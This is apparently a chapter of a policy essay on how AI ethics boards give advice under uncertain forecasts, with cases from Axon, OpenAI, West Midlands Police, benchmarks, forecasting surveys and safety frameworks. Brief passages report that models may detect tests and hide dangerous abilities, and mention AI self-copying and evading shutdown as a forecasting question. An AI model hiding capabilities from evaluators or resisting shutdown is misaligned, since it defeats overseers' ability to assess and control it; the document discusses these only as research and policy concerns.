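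In 2022 Axon asked the board about a pilot in which a few police forces would use drones armed with Tasers, only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly proposed putting such drones in schools, a plan the board had never reviewed. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

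The members who resigned from Axon's ethics board knew the company was entitled to reject their advice. They objected that, after they had opposed a narrow trial, Axon announced a far more ambitious use without giving them time to examine it. The resignations probably had more effect than the vote, but they could work only once, since a company can replace a board with people who are less likely to leave. Axon now has an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council.

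The advice on facial recognition has lasted less well. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Smith described the trial as early field research. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the old board, worried that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and outside review. The technology may well have improved enough to meet the board's 2019 conditions, but the people who set them had left without naming anyone else to check.

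OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, less than two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. Most of its eight members study mental health or how technology affects young people. They advise on what healthy use of AI looks like, so scientists are defining a term that involves both technical and value judgments. OpenAI has said it remains responsible for its decisions.

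At a meeting in January 2026, the council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. In March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

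A much better age check would address the worry about children but would not help lonely adults. Because the advice became public through a newspaper, outsiders cannot tell how much weight each member gave to each reason. It is also unclear how much the advice influenced OpenAI, which had its own commercial and legal reasons to hesitate.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences value judgments indirectly, by choosing directors who will have to balance safety against profit. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose a growing share of the board, and since April 2026 the directors they chose have formed a majority. The trustees do not publish opinions on particular models. They have more power than any advisory council, but it is harder to see how they use it. They depend on Anthropic's staff for most of the facts, and a large enough majority of shareholders can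 change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier identify five choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They do not think one design suits every company. The responsibilities they consider range from helping to assess risks to interpreting a company's ethical principles, so one board could end up making both technical and value judgments. The experience of company boards suggests that the timing of a board's review also matters. Axon's members reviewed the pilot in time to vote on it, but heard about the school drones too late to do more than object.

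### A police committee that asked for the numbers

West Midlands Police, one of the largest forces in England, has had a data ethics committee since 2019. Its unpaid members come from fields such as law, computer science and community work. They advise the chief constable and the elected police commissioner on tools that the force's data analysts want to build. The public can read the minutes and many of the proposals, which is more than any of the company boards offers. Researchers have studied this record, including Marion Oswald, who was not a neutral observer because she chaired the committee. Members repeatedly asked how accurate a model was, what data it used and what officers would do with the result.

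Their best-known case was Most Serious Violence, a model that analysts built with British government funding. It was supposed to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. *Wired* reported in 2020 that the developers had claimed up to 75% accuracy until they found a coding error in the training data. After they corrected it, accuracy fell below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support the model in that state, and the developers stopped work on it.

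The committee routinely asked for performance figures, so the developers had to show it the bad ones, even though the committee did not find the error itself. A board that had discussed fairness and privacy only in general terms might have approved the same model without learning that it hardly worked.

The committee had good reason to ask about both the error rate and how the police intended to respond, because the acceptable error rate depends on the response. Suppose one in five of the people a model flags would go on to commit a violent offence. Many people would accept four mistakes to reach that one person if the police offered everyone flagged a youth worker, but far fewer would if the police stopped and searched them all.

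The committee can do this only for tools that somebody submits. In January 2026 the force's chief constable, who retired within days, told Parliament that Microsoft Copilot had generated a reference to a football match that never took place. His officers had cited the match when they advised keeping an Israeli club's supporters away from a game in Birmingham. Copilot is a general-purpose AI assistant, not a model that the force's analysts had built.

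## How uncertain are the AI forecasts on which advice depends?

The West Midlands committee could ask how accurate a model was because analysts had already built and tested it. Many AI advisers, however, have to judge systems that will change before anyone acts on the advice. The payments board, for example, needs to know what the agent can do today and how much the next version will differ. It also needs to know how the agent will behave with real invoices and fraudsters, and how people will respond, including whether approvers will become inattentive. The evidence is best on what systems can do today, but even there a published score can mislead.

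### What systems can do now

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts an AI system into small puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve every game, while the best models scored under 1%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the same standard setup.

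A low score is riskier as a reason to relax restrictions on an agent than as a reason for caution. Suppose that in March a board had used the score to tell a company that it need not restrict an agent's access to unfamiliar computer systems, because the agent could not work out how to use them. The evidence for this premise would have looked strong in March and very weak by September. If another board had used the same score to advise against relying on the agent for unfamiliar work, its advice would have become outdated just as quickly. But by following that advice for too long, the company would have missed some savings without putting anyone in danger.

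The March figure was also less informative than it seemed. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level, compared with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a level very inefficiently scores almost nothing. That is a reasonable way to measure learning, but a board worried about an agent getting past a security barrier mainly wants to know whether it can get past at all. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which describes the previous version of the test, warns that scores below 5% are generally not meaningful. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on that version and 53% on the one before it, so a score near zero may show only that a test is too hard to measure progress.

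Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to the test. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it went along. No leading model had got beyond the first level with the official setup. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup and 62.7% with the official one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapted setup.

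The model's measured ability depends on the test settings, so none of these figures is definitive. A standard setup makes companies easier to compare, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number. But a board that wants to know what a determined user could make the model do should probably look at the higher number, because that user can also change the settings. To learn how its own company's product will perform, a board should test the product as customers will use it.

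### How fast that will change

The evaluation group METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduced an analysis in which this length had been doubling every 6.6 months, but every 4.6 months since October 2024. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 12 and the faster one by about 37. If an agent can now do tasks that take an expert an hour, a board advising on the next two years would have to plan for tasks of about 12 hours or about 37, and neither trend is certain to continue.

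Advisers can also ask forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them on the 38 of 172 questions that have since been settled. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, as shown by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

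| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so forecasters do not always underestimate progress. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median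 was not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. A board that cannot afford a forecasting study can at least extend the current trend and ask its experts why they expect something different.

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on these surveys, gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. That outcome is consistent with the forecast, but anyone who had planned around 2040 would have been 14 years late.

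Some forecasts became outdated even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1 hours.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ by decades. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to the news site Digg. The institute's experts were far more sceptical in the spring. Their median forecast gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance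 by 2050. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance by 2039.

Part of this disagreement is about the definition of AGI. Legg's "minimal" AGI can do the kinds of thinking most people can do. The institute's AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could expect the first by 2028 and the second in 2045 without contradiction. An ethics board that asks when AGI will arrive without choosing a definition may get two correct answers that support opposite advice.

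Even a carefully collected figure can be mislabeled. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Its survey had asked them what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would also have answered 23%. After a reader pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

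Good forecasts have become cheaper. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, and the professionals won by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. But it is unclear how well AI systems answer conditional questions, such as how much fraud would rise if a company dropped human approval. These are the questions advisers ask most, and they are hard to score because only one policy is carried out and the outcome of the other is never observed.

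### How systems behave in use

A model can do very well on a test without helping its users much. Some models outperform experts on written questions about biology, and governments and companies worry that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, while the others had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

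Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had predicted 27% and superforecasters 12%. In the tournament, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on tests, but here they overestimated how much beginners would achieve with them. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

This does not prove that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through nearly every stage. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical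 task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial shows even less about the models of late 2026. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 arriving partway through. Some of their difficulties came from the models, which often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Better models could remove that obstacle. Other difficulties arose because the work requires manual skill, and a better chatbot may help less with those. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

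The trial gives a board good reason not to treat a high score on a biology exam as a measurement of danger. It is much weaker evidence that the danger is low, since newer models or more experienced users could change the result. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone with bad intentions would have to find.

Ordinary tests can also mislead evaluators about how a system will behave. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that models may detect a test and could hide dangerous abilities. It wanted evaluators to examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users, which is roughly what the biology trial did. That trial took eight weeks with 153 people, and companies released two new models in that time.

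### How people and institutions respond

Advice about jobs, schools or elections depends more on how people use AI than on what it can do. The UN panel cited American data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19%. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That is plausible, although the studies also differed in data and methods. An adviser in a third country has little basis for predicting which result to expect there.

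Governments' reactions are just as hard to predict. In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models, but a board that had assumed governments would not restrict such models would have had to reconsider.

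The UN panel named seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemistry and biology, and when that could lead to a deliberate pandemic
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, which companies do not measure in a standard way
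- the full effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws, standards and company policies on AI work
- how people's use of AI affects their autonomy and culture, and in time whole societies

Better tests of models would help mainly with the question about chemistry and biology, and would only partly answer it. The answers to the other questions depend on what employers, governments and users do, or on what happens in mines and data centres. An ethics board could therefore know exactly how capable models will become and still not know what effects its advice would have, though much of the public argument about AI forecasts is about capability.

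### Forecasts of catastrophe

A forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on all of these uncertain claims at once, so estimates unsurprisingly vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and experts at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The institute later found that the people who had been most accurate on short-term questions did not lean towards either side, so an adviser cannot settle the disagreement by trusting whoever has the better record.

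The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out why people disagree about the risk from AI. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, it chose 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them discuss it for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

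Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years. They mostly disagreed about timing and about where to start reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to many large animals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

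The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. An advisory body should therefore not count on the next few years of evidence to produce agreement. These groups were chosen because they disagreed, however, so the members of a more typical committee might move closer to agreement.

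Sometimes the body will not need agreement on the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the catastrophe. Under the payments board's formula, someone who puts the chance at 20% should support the precaution if the catastrophe would be more than 4 times as bad as taking the precaution needlessly. For someone who puts the chance at 0.12%, it must be more than about 830 times as bad. Both would support a minor precaution against a disaster on that scale, but they could easily disagree about halting AI development for a decade. One sceptic in the study thought the same policies were justified whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

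More recent surveys show how much these forecasts depend on the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave these chances of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

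Experts gave a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62% chance of happening by 2050. Superforecasters gave it 70% and the public 35%. Experts also thought that, if such a disaster occurs, it has an even chance of happening by 2035. These forecasts are much more useful to a company board than the ones about human extinction, because they cover a period in which the board may still exist.

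The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about benefits. Experts forecast over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI progress is rapid. The forecasts in both surveys are conditional on rapid progress, so a board that uses one survey to argue for slowing AI down or speeding it up ought to look at the other.

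### Is this harder than bioethics?

AI advisers usually have less time than bioethics advisers before their facts change. For more than thirty years, no laboratory came close to the 14-day limit on embryo research, while the first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were badly out of date within six months. But some bioethics advice has had to change just as quickly. Germany's vaccine committee revised its advice on AstraZeneca several times in early 2021. The committee knew roughly which trial data to expect, whereas AI advisers may hear about a new ability only when a company announces it.

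Interested parties have controlled evidence before. Surgeons chose which psychosurgery patients the National Commission could study, and Dow Chemical ran the dioxin experiment. But outsiders could check more of the evidence in those cases than they can for AI. Independent psychologists examined the surgeons' patients, and pathologists reread Dow's slides twelve years later. The UN panel found that AI developers largely design the methods for evaluating their own models and that government experts mainly see the test results companies choose to share. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer keeps private.

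Advisers in AI and bioethics have similarly few past cases of the worst outcomes to study. Advisers on gain-of-function research, for instance, had no laboratory-made pandemic to examine. For everyday harms, AI advisers may have more evidence than most bioethics commissions had. Millions of people use the same chatbot, so a company can count wrong payments or dangerous replies across far more cases than a treatment given to seven embryos could provide.

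Predicting how people will respond is hard in both fields. The fetal tissue panel could not find out whether a treatment that did not yet exist would lead to more abortions, and AI advisers face similar questions about jobs that do not exist yet. But some of the questions AI advisers face are much easier to answer. The payments company could add a few false invoices to the queue and learn within weeks whether its approvers catch mistakes.

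## How can advice be written when it rests on an uncertain forecast?

Advisers often have to make recommendations while the forecast is still uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that the evidence may come too late to be used.

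### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, argues that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It warns that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators do not clearly understand the risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard can keep the evidence from emerging, because companies choose what to disclose about their models and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. The three also noted that in 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that industries facing regulation have made similar requests ever since.

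Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, for instance by banning its release. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by making them register large models or report accidents. Casper and colleagues listed 15 such measures and found that by February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and Britain only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

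The two groups are closer than this exchange suggests. In a fuller 2025 version of their case, Bommasani's group asked governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms and protect outside researchers. They also acknowledged that tobacco companies had exploited inconclusive studies. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 safety report.

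Some of their remaining disagreements are factual. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model unnecessarily "practically negligible", since it amounts to some extra paperwork. Someone who expects reporting duties to grow into heavier rules would disagree, and experience with earlier reporting laws could help settle whether that growth is likely. It is also a factual question whether evidence of a harm is missing because the harm is rare or because outsiders could not look for it.

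The disagreement about values concerns substantive rules. A "high evidentiary standard" for banning a model gives little guidance unless it specifies how probable the harm has to be. Casper and colleagues don't give a figure either, so a government that accepted both papers would still not know when to ban a model.

Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the seventeen signatories had company ties that the 2024 statement did not disclose. The signatories later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, and the 2025 version names some of them. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check an argument more carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

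California has roughly followed the order that Casper and colleagues recommend. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed the state's transparency act, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Saying how sure the advisers are

A body that has to advise now can at least state how confident it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has fixed phrases for probability, such as "likely", and a separate scale for confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Many medical panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence from very low to high, and separately rate their recommendation as strong or conditional. A panel can therefore strongly recommend a cheap precaution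 against a deadly disease while admitting that the evidence is weak. Readers can see that the strength of the advice comes partly from a value judgment.

Announcements about AI often lack such a scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reported "preliminary evidence" that the company's upcoming model Astra "may meet" the highest risk level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* said that OpenAI now believed the model met that level. "May meet" could describe a 10% chance or a 90% chance, and an ethics board giving advice between the two announcements would have needed to know which.

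Readers don't use scales as the writers intend. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in experiments in 24 countries that people took the climate panel's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel had specified. Printing the numbers beside the phrases helped. A scale also can't make a forecast accurate, as the forecasters who gave low odds to AI's recent successes in mathematics showed.

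### Agreeing for now: immunity certificates

In 2020 Germany's health minister asked the German Ethics Council about certificates for people who had recovered from Covid-19, which might exempt them from some restrictions. Scientists could not yet prove immunity with enough certainty, and the minister wanted to know what the council would say if they could. In *Immunity Certificates during the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020), all 24 council members advised against certificates for the time being, but they split 12 to 12 on what to do if reliable proof became available.

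Twelve members would then introduce certificates in stages, starting where the certificates could protect vulnerable people or where a job requires physical closeness. The other twelve would reject certificates even if the tests were reliable. They feared that people would infect themselves to get a certificate, that employers would prefer workers who had one, and that a two-tier society would follow.

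The minister would not have learned from a plain "no" that a better test would satisfy half of the council and leave the other half opposed. Gethmann (2020), a philosopher who presented the supporters' view to the press, argued that research was moving so fast that the government needed moral guidance ready in case the evidence improved.

But the council's condition was less precise than it looked. The supporters wrote that deciding when certainty is adequate is "not a purely scientific-medical question", but did not suggest a level of certainty. Whether a test result was certain enough also depended on how far the virus had spread. Suppose a test detects every immune person and wrongly clears 2% of the others. If 2% of the population is immune, then among 10,000 people the test correctly clears 200 and wrongly clears 196, so nearly half of the certificates would be false. If 20% is immune,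 the same test correctly clears 2,000 and wrongly clears 160, so only about 7% would be false.

Many of the opponents' reasons were forecasts about how many people would infect themselves, whether others would stop wearing masks and whether legislators could prevent abuse by employers. They also thought the benefits would be small because few Germans had caught the virus, and a large outbreak would have changed that. The minister had asked members to assume an answer about immunity, but had left these social forecasts open. Norms clearly mattered too, and the opponents wrote that norms divided the council more than science did. The council could have asked them whether they would still object if a local trial found no self-infection and no abuse.

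Despite the even split, the two sides partly agreed. The opponents would have let doctors certify relatives and friends of vulnerable people so that they could visit. Six of the supporters wanted employers to consider placing recovered staff in riskier positions straight away, if the staff volunteered and kept following the usual precautions.

The supporters had expected no vaccine in the short term, but Germany began vaccinating three months later. The German Ethics Council's *Special rules for vaccinated people?* (2021) opposed lifting restrictions for vaccinated individuals, partly because they might still spread the virus. In May 2021 the government exempted both vaccinated and recovered people from some restrictions. It accepted an earlier positive test for the virus itself as proof of recovery, although the council had concentrated on antibody tests. Conditional advice covers only the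 conditions its writers thought of, so an advisory body should also say which other changes would make it reconsider.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

AI companies have written conditional advice to themselves in the form of if-then commitments. A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, the company will tighten security and monitor how the model is used. Bommasani's group liked this format because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on how to respond to it.

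Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have followed, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. They have also changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. That is a sensible way to handle an uncertain forecast if the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the possible harm. Its weakness is that a company can almost never rule out a danger completely, so it has to decide how much doubt it will accept before adding safeguards.

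Companies can also respond differently to the same label. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level, while OpenAI would pause development only until its safeguards met a specified standard. Nvidia required an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, to approve the risk assessment for any model in its highest category.

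A company can also change its own threshold. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge. An executive had said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". On February 24, Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

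The objection and the executive's argument are both partly right. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, holding back a second one prevents less harm. This technical claim is often true, but it doesn't follow that a company may add its own share of the harm. Whether it may is a value judgment, and if every company reasons this way, none will stop. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, people disagreed about what the old format had promised. One participant thought that if-then commitments had always been meant to work through government policy and had allowed for "escape clauses". Another thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay as depending on what other companies did. Writing such exceptions into the "if" would have prevented this confusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July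 8, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising its framework. That same day, the company said that its model Astra might be at the critical level. The changes may well have been improvements, since OpenAI had drafted the old text before it had such a model. But outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a convenient change when a company makes it while its own model is under assessment. An ethics board could ask that the rules in force when testing starts apply to that model and that any changes apply only to the next one.

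A more basic limitation of thresholds is that a capability is only a proxy for risk, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out. The same model is more dangerous if many people want to misuse it and less dangerous if suppliers control access to the materials those people need. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, may not show up in a capability test.

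Companies also often measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the best one already available, ten releases can make the risk about 2.6 times as high (1.1 to the power of 10), even though each release passes the test. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline would reveal this increase.

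### Burdens of proof and review clauses

When the evidence is inconclusive, advice depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Seven of the German council's members wanted wide use of immunity certificates, and Gethmann explained that they placed the burden on the state that restricts freedom, not on the citizen who wants it back. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, placed it on developers. It said that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally this would be a full safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about the risks, as in aviation, but OpenAI called that an aspiration.

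These choices are compatible because both place the burden on the party that imposes something on others. The council's seven members were thinking of people who remained under restrictions although they had probably stopped being a danger to others. A developer that continues a risky training run may impose the danger on people who never agreed to it.

A body that says who bears the burden of proof must also say how much proof is required and who will judge it. Courts distinguish between proof "beyond reasonable doubt" and proof that a claim is more likely than not. An AI board that asks a developer to "demonstrate safety" has not set a comparable standard. Bengio and colleagues also found no established mechanism for checking developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, so a company can write the safety argument and also decide that it is good enough.

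Advisers can include review clauses in case today's answer becomes wrong. The UN panel wrote that in a field moving this fast, "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision". The German supporters of certificates proposed a law with an expiry date, a duty to monitor and correct side effects, and a full evaluation at the end. Each certificate would also be valid for a cautiously set period, which officials could adjust as medical knowledge changed.

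Germany later showed that such flexibility can be both useful and disruptive. In January 2022, after a new variant had begun reinfecting people, it cut the validity of proof of recovery from Covid-19 from six months to three. Many people lost their status overnight. A body can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which findings would trigger a change and how much notice people will get. For AI, a trigger such as a new capability result will often work better than an annual date, because test scores have gone out of date quickly. The body must also decide which rule applies until the review is finished, since letting a ban lapse favours a different side from keeping it in force.

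### Who should set the acceptable level of risk?

Every threshold depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in some older industries have stated the acceptable level as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite American guidance under which a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI companies' frameworks usually contain no such numbers.

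Developers know their systems best, but they profit from a release and outsiders bear much of the risk. Independent experts have less to gain and can estimate how likely a disaster is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths the public should accept. Governments have a better claim to decide this, at least where voters can remove them. They also have a practical advantage, which an example with invented numbers can show.

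Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a company's model will cause an attack that kills more than 50 people. Experts estimate that ten groups a year would use the model to attempt one. The company stays within the limit if the model raises each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000, so engineers can look for capabilities that would raise it further. If a hundred groups would try, a model that raises each group's chance by 1 in 100,000 exceeds the limit tenfold. And if ten companies each use their full allowance, the public faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. No company can decide alone how to divide a national limit among all of them.

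Governments are slow, however, and many lack the staff to assess the newest models. A precise limit could also create false confidence, because nobody has data on AI disasters comparable to the decades of data engineers have on aircraft failures. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to seek public input on the thresholds, for instance through panels of different groups. The most defensible division seems to be for governments to set the acceptable level of harm after public debate, for independent experts to translate it into capability thresholds, and for developers to show that they have stayed below them. Until a government sets that level, a company's ethics board can state the level of risk it has assumed, so that others can challenge it.

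### Finding out whether the forecast matters

Before a board tries to settle a disagreement about a forecast, it should check whether the result would change its advice. Suppose the engineers at the payments company now disagree about the chance that, without human approval, a single fault will misdirect thousands of payments in the coming year. Some say 2% and others say 20%. As before, one board member would keep the approval step if the chance is above 1%, and another only if it is above 10%. The first counts the small businesses that might close, and the second counts only refunds.

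| | Keep approval above 1% | Keep approval above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2% | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| Forecast of 20% | Restrict | Restrict |

Three of the four cells in the grid are marked "restrict", but most members might belong in the fourth, so the count doesn't show that a majority favours restriction. The grid does show where more evidence could change the advice. A member with the 1% threshold will favour restriction whichever forecast is right. The choice of forecast matters only to members with the 10% threshold, who need to know whether the risk is above or below 10%. A study that lowered the estimate from 20% to 12% would change nobody's advice, but a further drop to 8% would change theirs.

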